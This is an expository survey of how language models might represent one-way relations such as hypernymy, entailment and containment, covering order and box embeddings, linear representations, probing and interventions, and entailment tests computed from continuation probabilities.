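# Direction, Entailment and Containment in the Internal Representations of Language Models

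## What it means for a representation to carry direction and containment

Language models turn text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and researchers usually compare two vectors by how close they are. Closeness captures a good deal of meaning. For example, the vector for *dog* tends to be closer to the vector for *cat* than to that for *carburettor*. But many relations between concepts hold in only one direction. Every dog is an animal, but most animals are not dogs. Similarly, "Ana bought a red car" implies "Ana bought a car", but not the reverse. Researchers have designed vectors to represent these one-way relations, and have also looked for them in ordinary language models, which nobody designed to represent them.

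A relation is directional if it can hold from A to B without holding from B to A. One statement entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. *A Vector Logic for Extensional Formal Semantics* (Quigley, 2024) defines this formally as the second statement being true in every model where the first is true. A "model" here is a way of assigning things and sets to words, not a neural network. Containment is the corresponding relation between concepts. The concept *dog* is contained in *animal* because everything that falls under *dog* also falls under *animal*. This containment holds exactly when "this is a dog" entails "this is an animal".

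Linguists call *animal* a hypernym of *dog*, and *dog* a hyponym of *animal*. WordNet, a hand-built database of English word senses, links tens of thousands of concepts by this is-a relation, and many studies of language models use it as ground truth.

### From text to activations to the next token

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the standard design, the transformer, as a running total. Each layer adds two things to the vector at each position:

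new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, while the feed-forward network works on one position at a time. A token's activation at a given layer is its vector after that layer. *Bank* starts from the same vector in every sentence (apart from any marking of its position), but by the middle layers its activation can differ between a text about rivers and one about loans.

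At the top of the stack the model has to choose a next token. It holds a fixed vector for every token in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector, and multiplies it with the last activation, coordinate by coordinate, summing the results. This sum, the dot product, is the token's score. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, write λ(x) for the last activation after text x and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of token y:

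P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), with the sum running over every token y′

If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with scores of 3 and 1, the model would give them probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

If we stretch and skew all the unembedding vectors with an invertible matrix and apply a compensating change to the activations, the formula gives the same probabilities, but the angle between *dog* and *animal* changes. The model's behaviour alone therefore doesn't determine how close two words are, so anyone making a claim about geometry has to choose coordinates and justify the choice.

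### What closeness leaves out

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Since u·v equals v·u, the cosine does not depend on the order of the vectors. Ordinary distance is also symmetric.

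An is-a hierarchy is a partial order. *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures* (Vilnis, Li and colleagues, 2018) lists the three conditions such a relation must meet. Every item stands in the relation to itself. If the relation holds both ways between two items, they are the same item. If it holds from a to b and from b to c, it also holds from a to c. For example, a poodle is a dog and a dog is an animal, so a poodle is an animal. The relation may also hold in neither direction between two items, as with dogs and cats.

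Vectors can satisfy all of this if they are compared coordinate by coordinate. In *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015) proposed that one term falls under another when each of its coordinates is at least as large. Smaller coordinates mean a more general concept, and the origin is the most general. If *animal* is at (1,1), *dog* at (3,2) and *cat* at (2,4), then *dog* and *cat* both fall under *animal* because all their coordinates are at least 1. Neither falls under the other, because *dog* has the larger first coordinate and *cat* has the larger second. A *poodle* at (4,3) would fall under *dog*, and therefore also under *animal*.

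Vendrov and colleagues also measure how badly a pair breaks the rule. For "A is a B", they take each coordinate where B exceeds A, square the excess, and add up the squares. A total of zero means the relation holds.

| Statement | Cosine of the pair | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| a dog is an animal | 0.98 | 0 |
| an animal is a dog | 0.98 | 5 |
| a cat is an animal | 0.95 | 0 |
| an animal is a cat | 0.95 | 10 |
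| a dog is a cat | 0.87 | 4 |
| a cat is a dog | 0.87 | 1 |

Each value in the cosine column appears twice because cosine is the same in both directions. Cosine similarity is also not transitive. If two terms count as related when their cosine exceeds 0.9, *dog* is related to *animal* and *animal* is related to *cat*, but *dog* is not related to *cat*. Changing the threshold does not help, because no threshold can distinguish "a dog is an animal" from "an animal is a dog".

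The vectors in the example encode the whole hierarchy, including its direction, but cosine similarity discards this information, much as it discards relations in real language models. A low or uninformative cosine is therefore weak evidence that a relation is missing.

### Vectors built to hold an order

The coordinate rule started a line of work on embeddings, which are vectors that a program learns for a fixed set of items. Vendrov and colleagues used the is-a links of WordNet, which number 838,073 among 82,192 concepts when indirect links are included, and held back 4,000 as a test. They trained a 50-number vector for each concept so that true pairs would not violate the rule and corrupted pairs would violate it by a large amount. The order embeddings classified 90.6% of test pairs correctly, while the same system with symmetric cosine in place of the order rule reached 84.2%. A method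 that chained together the known links, with no learning, reached 88.2%, which is above the cosine version and only slightly below the order embeddings.

The coordinate rule cannot express that nothing is both a dog and a cat. In the small example, the point (3,4) falls under both *dog* and *cat*, and any two terms have such a point in common. Vilnis and colleagues proved a general form of this for versions of the scheme that assign probabilities, in which learning that something is a plant can never lower the probability that it is a dog. They instead represented each concept by a box with a lower and an upper corner. A box inside another represents containment, overlapping boxes represent concepts that share members, and boxes that do not touch represent disjoint concepts. The software library *Box Embeddings* (2021) illustrates overlap with the banana, which belongs in the boxes for both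 *herb* and *fruit*.

*Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings* (2018) uses a third shape, a cone in hyperbolic space. Hyperbolic space is curved, and its volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, as the number of branches in a tree grows with depth. *Inferring Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora via Hyperbolic Embeddings* (2019) describes it as a continuous version of a tree. Each concept is a point with a cone spreading outward from it, and the concepts inside that cone are its hyponyms.

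All three were designed to solve an engineering problem, with the geometry fixed in advance and the vectors trained to obey an order. They establish which shapes could carry containment, but not whether a network trained only to predict the next token arrives at any of them. Quigley proves that logical semantics has a faithful counterpart in vector operations, but the proof likewise doesn't establish whether such a network learns that counterpart.

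### Concepts as directions

The leading idea about ordinary language models, the linear representation hypothesis, is simpler than boxes or cones. It holds that concepts correspond to directions in a model's vector space. In the version that Park and colleagues start from, a direction represents a concept if adding it to the last activation makes the concept more probable in the output and does not affect unrelated concepts. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

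The linear representation hypothesis is popular but imprecise. A strong version, that every concept a network uses is a direction, is false as stated, because some models place the days of the week on a circle. A weak version, that some concepts are directions, is well supported but nearly impossible to refute, because any concept that turns out not to be a direction can be treated as an exception. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family". Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and set of test texts. The layer matters because much of the theory concerns the last one, where the formula for next-token probabilities applies, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

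Representing containment requires a link between one concept's direction and another's. Separate directions for *dog* and *animal* would mean that the model separates dogs from other things and animals from other things, but not that it represents dogs as animals. The link could be that every activation with a strong *dog* component also has a strong *animal* component, or it could be a fixed geometric relation between the two directions.

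### Three senses of "discrete"

One way continuous vectors could hold discrete structure is by giving each concept a separable counterpart inside the model. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts. Single neurons often aren't separable counterparts, because many respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions or other shapes that span many neurons.

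Another sense is sharp membership, in which a word either belongs to a category or doesn't. Park and colleagues attach to each attribute the set of tokens that have it, and define *mammal* as subordinate to *animal* if the first set lies inside the second. Inside a model, sharp membership would appear as a gap in scores, with members high, non-members near zero, and few words in between. If robins scored well above penguins on *bird*, a researcher could still choose a cutoff for counting words as birds, but the sharp boundary would come from that cutoff and not from the model's representation.

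The most demanding sense requires symbol-like parts that can recombine. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formulates the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that an activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts it encodes. The sum of *dog*, *chase* and *cat* is the same for "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog". To distinguish these sentences, the model must encode fillers in roles, such as *dog* as subject and *cat* as object, in a way that lets the same filler move to another role. A natural test is to swap one filler for another inside the model's encoding of a whole list or sentence. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports experiments of this kind, which replace one word of a five-word list, or one subject or object of a sentence.

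A representation can have some of these properties without the others. A direction for *red*, for example, can be a distinct unit and still come in degrees, while a lookup table of is-a pairs has sharp membership but no parts to recombine.

### Probes, baselines and interventions

Researchers often look for such structure with a probe, a simple model trained to predict a property from activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates and uses it to predict a label, such as "noun" or "refers to an animal". If the predictions are accurate on new examples, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

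A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to label parts of speech, then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probes again. Random labels mean nothing, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the flexible probe was so good at memorising random labels, its score on the real task is very weak evidence about ELMo.

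A poor score is also ambiguous. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white discs scored 62 to 75%, while probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99%. The model did represent the board, but by whose discs they were rather than by their colour. Conversely, a probe for is-a relations can score well without using both words in a pair, because it may learn that *animal* is usually the general one and ignore the other word.

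Hewitt and Liang's random labels are one kind of shuffled baseline, which repeats a measurement after randomly reassigning labels or vectors. Park and colleagues use another kind, assigning each word a different word's unembedding vector and refitting their concept directions. A pattern that survives the shuffle comes from the method or from high-dimensional space in general, while one that disappears depends on which vector belongs to which word. Such a disappearance is only weak evidence of hierarchy, because shuffling destroys topic, word frequency and grammar along with is-a relations, and any of them could have produced the original result.

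None of this shows whether the model uses the information. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so its success may be unrelated to the model's own predictions. Lee and colleagues call the two questions formation and use. Testing use requires an intervention, in which researchers change an activation, run the remaining layers, and check whether the output changes as expected. They may delete a direction, add one, or paste in part of an activation from another text.

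Deleting the direction a probe reads is not a conclusive test of whether a model uses a fact, because the activation may also hold that fact elsewhere. In a two-number example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), an activation holds the same fact y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a newly trained one recovers y perfectly from the second. Jiang also tested actual networks and found that, after the probe's direction was deleted, new probes regained the original accuracy in every case checked. In one pretrained model whose task was to track whether a count was odd or even, deleting a single direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, which would normally be taken as proof that the model did not use it. Removing directions one after another until no linear probe could recover the fact eliminated almost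 all of the model's accuracy.

An intervention that changes the output as predicted may do so for the wrong reason. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that edited activations often leave the range that the model produces naturally. For example, suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of a state at the right edge with the second coordinate of a state at the top gives a point about 1.4r from the centre, outside the circle. Sometimes this displacement has no effect on the later layers. In other cases it activates pathways that are normally dormant, and these produce the predicted change in output.

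Controls help narrow down why an edit changes a model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compares its edits with random ones of the same length and also measures how often they damage answers they should have left alone. The random edits had much less effect, but on Llama 3.1 8B the main method still made 21% of previously correct answers about other concepts wrong. Even an edit without these side effects shows only that the edited part of the activation can affect the output, not how the model computes it.

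### Three yardsticks for a match

If a model holds a hierarchy and uses it, we can ask whether that hierarchy matches the language the model learned from by comparing it with three things.

A dictionary such as WordNet is the most convenient standard for judging whether one concept contains another, but it records lexicographers' judgement, and its links are uneven. Vendrov and colleagues note that *person* sits directly beneath *organism*, while *cat* is eight steps below it. A model that disagreed with WordNet about such distances would not obviously be wrong.

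The word statistics of the training text are closer than WordNet to what the model had to learn from. The simplest is co-occurrence, or how often two words appear near each other. Lee and colleagues report that some relations, such as country to capital, take a linear form in models when the pairs co-occur often in the training data, but not when they co-occur rarely. This correlation doesn't establish that frequency causes the linear form, but it raises the possibility that a structure matching WordNet is a by-product of co-occurrence counts.

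The strictest standard for comparison is the grammar that generated the text, which is available only when researchers write the grammar themselves. They can then train a model on an artificial language and compare its activations with known labels, but they must choose those labels carefully. Jiang trained networks to predict how deeply nested a position is in a string of brackets. A network can do this by counting, because depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The strings "([" and "[(" have the same depth but need different closing brackets, so testing whether the network keeps track of what contains what requires a label that distinguishes them.

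## Containment and entailment computed from a model's text probabilities

Continuation is a one-way relation between texts. A language model can continue "red" as "red ruby", but it cannot continue "red ruby" as "red", because generated text only gets longer. The model gives every continuation a probability, and several groups have tried to compute containment and entailment from these probabilities without examining activations.

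### Distances that run one way

*An enriched category theory of language* (Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos, 2021) describes a language as a collection of texts joined by arrows. This approach comes from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the arrows between them. An arrow runs from text x to text y if y contains x, and is labeled with the probability P(y | x) that x extends to y. In the paper's example, the arrow from "red" to "red firetruck" is labeled 0.02, and the arrow from "red" to "red idea" is labeled 0.00001. The value from "red" to "blue sky" is 0 because "blue sky" does not contain "red".

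Probabilities multiply along a chain of extensions. If y extends x and z extends y, then

P(z | x) = P(y | x) · P(z | y)

Taking the negative logarithm turns the products into sums, which gives a distance:

d(x, y) = −log P(y | x)

An extension with probability 1 is at distance 0, an unlikely one is far away, and one with probability 0 is infinitely far away. Suppose "red" extends to "red ruby" with probability 0.02, and "red ruby" extends to "red ruby ring" with probability 0.1.

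| From | To | Probability | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | red ruby | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| red ruby | red ruby ring | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| red | red ruby ring | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| red ruby | red | 0 | infinite |

The first two distances add up to the third. A distance has to obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through y is never shorter than going straight from x to z. Here the two routes are equally long if y lies on the way from x to z. Otherwise, at least one leg of the detour is infinite, so the inequality still holds. Unlike an ordinary distance, this one is not symmetric.

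"At a finite distance from" is therefore a partial order, like the is-a relation, but it orders strings of words rather than concepts. The two orders agree on "red" and "red ruby", since red rubies are red things, but not on "diamond" and "fake diamond", since a fake diamond is not a diamond. "Dog" and "animal" are infinitely far apart in both directions because neither word contains the other.

Bradley and colleagues propose that the meaning of a text is the complete list of probabilities on the arrows leaving it. They combine two meanings by comparing the lists entry by entry. Taking the larger probability each time gives something like "or", and taking the smaller gives something like "and". They also define an implication that depends on context. In the version without probabilities, "red" implies "blue" in the context "French flag" if every text containing both "French flag" and "red"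 also contains "blue".

This implication depends on which words occur together in a text, so it can differ from entailment. The text "the dog barked" contains "dog" but not "animal", so in that context the implication from "dog" to "animal" fails, and in the version with probabilities its value is 0, even though every dog is an animal. The definition would recover the is-a relation only if people who mentioned dogs always went on to mention animals.

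Bradley and Vigneaux (2025), in *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models*, show how to compute the numbers on the arrows by multiplying a model's next-token probabilities, so a text can be extended only to the right. The values add up to 1 over a text's finished extensions, which have either ended or reached the model's maximum length. They don't form a probability distribution over all extensions, because P(x | x) is already 1 and outcomes such as "red ruby" and "red ruby ring" overlap.

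The construction works for every model that generates text one token at a time, even one that picks each token uniformly at random, so the one-way structure is not evidence that a model has learned anything. What a model has learned is reflected in the sizes of the distances.

Gaubert and Vlassopoulos (2024), in *Directed Metric Structures Arising in Large Language Models*, add a space for these distances to live in. They describe each text by its distance from every text in a fixed collection. With the collection "red", "red ruby", "red ruby ring", the lists are:

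- red: (0, infinite, infinite)
- red ruby: (3.91, 0, infinite)
- red ruby ring: (6.21, 2.30, 0)

The distance from one list to another is the largest amount by which the second exceeds the first, skipping places where the first is infinite. From "red ruby" to "red ruby ring", the excess is 2.30 in both of the remaining places, which matches the original distance. In the other direction, the distance is infinite because the excess in the third place is infinite. This rule closely resembles the violation score for order embeddings, which adds up the squared excesses instead of taking the largest.

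All the lists that satisfy the triangle inequalities form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. Each text lies along one of its edges, and the polyhedron generally has exponentially many further edges that correspond to groups of texts. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos also prove that describing texts by what they contain and describing them by what extends them lead to spaces with the same distances, after a technical enlargement. They derive an approximation in which the vector for a text is a weighted sum of vectors for its words, and note that a transformer's attention module computes something similar. This similarity between formulas does not show that trained attention modules compute these particular vectors.

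Much of this geometry would exist for any directed distances. *A Rose by Any Other Name Would Smell as Sweet* (2025) points out that the results of Bradley and colleagues are essentially a special case of a general theorem about such spaces. Gastaldi, Jarvis and colleagues (2026), in *Projective metric geometry of tropical nuclei*, work in a related geometry that any table of real numbers generates. At each point, a second table records how far every constraint is from becoming exact. Choosing a cutoff turns that table into yes-or-no entries, which yield a lattice. This is a finite hierarchy of concepts in which any two concepts have a nearest common generalisation. Raising the cutoff gives larger lattices in a fixed sequence. The method is a principled way to extract discrete structure from continuous numbers. But because it works for any table, finding such a lattice in a model would not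 by itself show that the model has discrete concepts.

### Representing a text by what could follow it

Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, made a similar idea computable on actual models. They represent a text by how likely each possible continuation of it is under the model. The score of a continuation is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long continuations don't score low just because they are long. For example, a continuation of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125 scores √(0.5 × 0.125) = 0.25.

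There are too many possible continuations to score them all, so Liu and colleagues compare two texts by sampling 20 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long. They score all 40 continuations twice, once after each text. The distance between the texts is the absolute difference between the logarithms of a continuation's two scores, averaged over the 40 continuations.

The representations also have an order, in which u lies below v if no continuation scores higher under u than under v. Real scores almost never meet this condition exactly, so Liu and colleagues measure how nearly they meet it. They form a third representation, the minimum, by taking the smaller of the two scores for each continuation. If u lies below v, the minimum equals u. Otherwise, whichever of u and v is closer to the minimum is more nearly below the other.

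For sentences, they take the lower one to be the one that follows. Their entailment test is that u entails v if the minimum is closer to v than to u. Here is an example with four continuations:

| Continuation | Score after u | Score after v | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| second | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| fourth | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If we add up the plain differences, the minimum is 0.1 from v and 0.2 from u, so the test gives "u entails v". The actual method averages differences of logarithms, which puts the minimum 0.06 from v and 0.10 from u and gives the same result.

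The minimum is lower than u exactly where u scores higher than v, and the same holds for v with the roles reversed. Subtracting one distance from the other therefore leaves the difference between the average log scores of u and v. In practice, Liu and colleagues use the same pooled continuations for both distances, so their test amounts to choosing whichever sentence makes those continuations more likely on average.

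As a result, the test always finds an entailment unless there is an exact tie, even between "a dog is barking" and "the shop is closed". It can't allow for pairs in which neither sentence entails the other, as a partial order must. It can only give the direction of an entailment that we already know exists.

It's also not obvious that the entailing sentence should have the higher scores, since a more specific sentence might rule out more continuations. Liu and colleagues argue that it should, because if u entails v, everything that follows from v also follows from u. They compare "Cody, the neighbor's dog, is barking" with "A dog is barking". "Therefore, I can't sleep" is a reasonable continuation of both, but "The dog's name is Spot" fits the second sentence and clashes with the first. The argument holds only if continuations like "Therefore, I can't sleep" are common enough to outweigh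 those like "The dog's name is Spot", which depends on how people write rather than on logic.

For words the order is reversed, and the more general word has the larger representation. Liu and colleagues score a word by the likelihood of whole passages with the word inserted in the middle. If a passage mentions a particular dog, as in "the dog is barking", "animal" can usually replace "dog". If it is about dogs in general, as in "any dog is an animal", more specific words such as "German Shepherd" can replace "dog" instead. Liu and colleagues suppose that references to particular things are more common, and the experiments are consistent with this. A larger representation therefore means a more specific sentence but a more general word, and the order alone does not determine which reading applies.

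The sentence experiment used only the entailment pairs from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The task was to determine which sentence in each pair entailed the other. The test beat guessing by 15.7% and methods based on the likelihood of one sentence after the other by 9.3%. On LLaMA-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, it was right for 63.6% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Other distance measures gave 64.1% to 65.9% on the same model.

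The word test used 166 pairs from WordNet, and its results were 12.7 to 18.1 percentage points better than guessing, depending on the model. Models generate text only forwards, so Liu and colleagues could not sample passages around a word. Instead, they took up to 100 paragraphs containing each word from Wikipedia. The 166 pairs come from 14 chains, such as *puppy*, *dog*, *canine*, *carnivore*, *predator*, *animal*, *organism*. A single misplaced word in that chain can cause errors in up to six pairs, so the effective sample is smaller than 166.

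Word frequency may also confound the test, because a common word raises the likelihood of almost any passage, and general words are often common. Beating chance doesn't rule this out. A fairer baseline would be a rule that always chooses the more frequent word as the more general. Liu and colleagues also report that the predicted relations almost never formed a loop, although the method doesn't require them to be transitive. But this probably follows from the scoring. If every word were scored on the same passages, the test would just rank words by average score, and a ranking cannot contain loops. The passages vary from pair to pair, but probably not enough to make loops common.

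Continuations carry a good deal of meaning. On seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, distances computed from Falcon-7B's continuations had an average correlation of 65.7 with the ratings, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Cosine similarity between the model's predictions for just the next token reached 22.4. But the representation evidently also captures much else about how texts continue. When Liu and colleagues left incomplete sentences without a final full stop, the correlation fell to 60.1, since a model is then likely to carry on the sentence instead of starting a new one. Appending "This sentence implies" to every sentence raised the correlation for LLaMA-13B from 65.3 to 77.8.

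### Entailment from the sentences people leave out

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) builds on the idea that people avoid saying what their previous sentences already entail. After "John has at least two cats", for example, hardly anyone would add "John has at least one cat". If people do avoid entailed sentences, then what they leave out gives information about entailment, and a model that predicts text perfectly must give those sentences low probability in the same contexts.

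They treat the meaning of a sentence as the set of situations in which it is true, so sentence x entails sentence y if the set for x lies inside the set for y. They begin with a deliberately crude speaker who chooses at random among the sentences the speaker believes. For this speaker, they prove that x entails y exactly when y is as likely to follow x as x is to follow itself:

p(x, y) = p(x, x)

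Here p(x, y) is the probability that a text begins with x and continues with y.

Suppose John has zero, one or two cats, each with probability 1/3. An honest speaker can say "at least one", say "at least two", or stop. With one cat there are two honest options, and with two cats there are three, all equally likely. The probability of "at least two" followed by "at least one" is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 0.037. Saying "at least two" twice has the same probability, so "at least two" entails "at least one". Saying "at least one" twice has probability 0.120, but "at least one" followed by "at least two" has only 0.037. The difference comes from the situation with one cat, where "at least one" is true and "at least two" is false. In general, every situation that breaks the entailment from x to y adds to p(x, x), the probability of saying x twice, and adds nothing to p(x, y), the probability of saying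 x and then y.

Real people don't choose true sentences at random. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore move to what they call Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers try to be informative without saying more than they need to. Such a speaker, having said x, says y with a probability proportional to

exp(α · information that y adds after x − cost of y)

The constant α sets how much the speaker cares about informing the listener, and the cost might be the length of the sentence. The listener is assumed to take in everything the speaker says, so a sentence that x entails adds no information.

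The rest of the derivation is short. If x entails y, the information term vanishes and only the cost remains. Stopping adds no information either, and neither does repeating y. Writing G(x) for everything that depends only on the first sentence, we get

p(x, y) = G(x) · exp(−cost of y)

p(x, stop) = G(x) · exp(−cost of stopping)

p(y, y) = G(y) · exp(−cost of y)

p(y, stop) = G(y) · exp(−cost of stopping)

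Dividing the first line by the second gives the same result as dividing the third by the fourth. In logarithms, the following score is zero:

score(x, y) = log p(x, y) − log p(x, stop) − log p(y, y) + log p(y, stop)

The score measures whether y is as redundant after x as it is after itself. Suppose x is "John has at least two cats" and y is "John has at least one cat". If stopping is ten times as likely as adding y, both after x and after y itself, the score is 0. Now suppose y is "One of them is orange". After y itself, stopping is still ten times as likely as adding y, but after x it is only twice as likely. The score is then log 5, or about 1.61, because y adds something new to x.

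The converse argument, from a zero score to entailment, has a gap. According to a later erratum to the paper, the score can also be zero when y nearly contradicts x. In that case, y is extremely informative in the few situations where both are true, which can offset the many situations where y is false.

The test is also hard to apply in practice because the probability of a sentence shrinks exponentially with its length. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimated that applying it to four-word sentences by counting sentences in a corpus would require about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would require ten million times as much data. A neural model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but p(y, y) is harder to estimate because people rarely say the same thing twice in a row, so training barely penalizes errors in it.

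They tried the test on an artificial language with three situations and speakers who followed the theory exactly. Scores were much closer to zero for entailed pairs than for other pairs, whether computed from simple counts or with a trigram model, which predicts each item from the two before it. The trigram model needed less data than simple counts did. They doubted that the method would work with neural models trained on natural language.

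### The test works in reverse

The score does work on natural language, but with the sign reversed. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) computed it with models from six families, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, on four large collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. According to the theory, entailed pairs should score near zero and other pairs mostly higher, but in all four collections higher scores went with entailment.

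The measure of success was how often a randomly chosen entailed pair outscored a randomly chosen pair without entailment. The reversed test beat both chance and a baseline that used only sentence length. It was far from perfect but improved as models got better at predicting text. In Pythia-12B, a model whose developers released copies from many stages of training, performance on three of the collections rose sharply together after about a billion training tokens.

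Contradictions don't explain the reversal. A contradictory sentence should be very unlikely after x, so the original theory also gives it a low score. When Merrill, Wu and colleagues removed contradictions and compared entailed pairs only with neutral ones, the results were broadly the same, although the link with model quality weakened in some cases. They also fitted a small regression with unconstrained weights on the four log probabilities, and the weights on p(x, y) and p(x, stop) had the reversed signs. The weights on the two terms for repeated sentences were smaller and less consistent, perhaps because transformers tend to copy text and so overestimate how often sentences repeat.

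The likelihood baselines used by Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. They assume that an entailed sentence is more likely to come after the sentence that entails it than before it, and judging by the reported margins, they score about six points above chance.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues looked for the cause in how people write. They took runs of six sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers, and used two trained classifiers, followed by a manual check, to find runs where the first five sentences entailed the sixth. This happened in 0.24% of runs from Wikipedia, 0.27% from books and 1.88% from one news collection. They estimated that speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce an entailed sentence at most about once in 100,000. About 44% of the entailed sentences repeated something, and about 36% were summaries or conclusions, as when a reviewer complains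 about several features of some oysters and ends by saying that they were fairly disappointing.

Repetition does not seem to explain the reversal. People might repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. If that were the reason, repeating x several times before y should have restored the original direction, because the listener would almost certainly have heard x. Instead, the reversed test worked even better. Inserting blank spaces instead of repetitions also helped, so the improvement probably came from the extra computation allowed by the additional tokens.

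Explanation is a better candidate. A conclusion is easier to take in once the reasons for it are on the table, so the cost of y may fall after x. Letting Δ(x, y) be the reduction in cost, the score becomes

score(x, y) = E(x, y) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y)

where E is the score that the original theory gives. If x usually helps to explain what it entails, Δ(x, y) can be large enough to push entailed pairs above the rest. This account also implies that irrelevant material in the premise should lower the score. It did so for all the models of around 70 billion parameters, with premises such as "Olivia lives in Paris. James lives in Tokyo." before "Olivia lives in France." Smaller models gave inconsistent results, and Merrill, Wu and colleagues call the evidence weak. They also acknowledge that the models might simply be misjudging the probabilities, in which case the reversal would reveal nothing about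 human speakers.

A more mundane possibility is that entailed sentences tend to be about the same things as their premises, and sentences on the same topic tend to follow each other in text. The pairs that Merrill, Wu and colleagues built from templates help separate entailment from shared topic. After "Olivia saw Mia", they compared "Mia was seen", which is entailed, with "Olivia was seen", which isn't. Both reuse one name from the premise, so topic cannot easily distinguish them, and the reversed test still did better than chance. Their sentences about giving and making things are a less clear test, because the wrong answers include odd sentences such as "Liam baked Noah".

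The original direction mostly worked better on two kinds of template. One kind used *and* and *or*, where "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia" but not "I saw James and Olivia". The other used numbers, where "at least two of the crops failed" entails "at least one" but not "at least three". In these pairs the logical relation depends on one small word or number, and it's hard to see how the premise would serve as an explanation. But if the test's sign depends on the type of sentence, someone has to supply the sign, and until a theory predicts it in advance, the score correlates with entailment but doesn't define it.

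The large collections also give little information about direction. They test whether x entails y but mostly not whether y entails x, so a symmetric measure of relatedness could do fairly well. Liu and colleagues' test has the opposite limitation, since it finds a direction but cannot detect whether there is an entailment. Running both kinds of test on the same pairs, in both orders and with unrelated pairs included, would show whether output probabilities are enough to determine both whether an entailment exists and its direction.

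All of these results come from older models. The newest in the 2024 study is Llama 2, from 2023, and the results may not carry over to the models of 2025 and 2026, which receive much more training after learning to predict text. Merrill, Wu and colleagues warn that the theory may fit less well for models trained on human preferences, because their probabilities no longer simply follow those of human writers. In Liu and colleagues' similarity tests, such training made little difference. LLaMA-13B had an average correlation of 65.3, and a version trained on human feedback had 65.9. But similarity is symmetric, so this result doesn't guarantee that direction is preserved equally well.

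### What would tie the probabilities to activations

Everything so far concerns the probabilities a model assigns to texts. The trigram model is a table of counts with no activations, yet its probabilities separated entailed pairs from others in the artificial language. So recovering entailment from a neural model's output doesn't show that its activations contain entailment as a distinct relation. Liu and colleagues describe their representations as possibly "not explicit" in the activations.

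For a single token there is an exact link. Taking the negative logarithm of the formula for next-token probabilities gives the one-way distance from x to x followed by y:

−log P(y | x) = log Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)) − λ(x)·γ(y)

If the vocabulary has only two tokens, with scores of 3 and 1, the distances are 0.13 and 2.13. The formula is asymmetric because x enters it as an activation and y as an unembedding vector. It relates a text to its next token rather than *dog* to *animal*. The distance for a 20-token continuation is the sum of 20 such distances, each with a new activation, so Liu and colleagues' representation of a sentence does not correspond to any one vector inside the model.

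The space that Bradley and colleagues build from one-way distances uses an arithmetic in which taking the minimum replaces addition, and addition replaces multiplication. Feed-forward networks with a common type of unit compute functions that can be described in a closely related arithmetic. Bradley and colleagues suggested looking for a deeper link between the two, but left open whether one exists in a trained model.

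A more direct experiment could train a probe to predict a pair's entailment score from the activation at the end of x, before the model has processed y. The test would need new sentences and new words, and a shuffled baseline.

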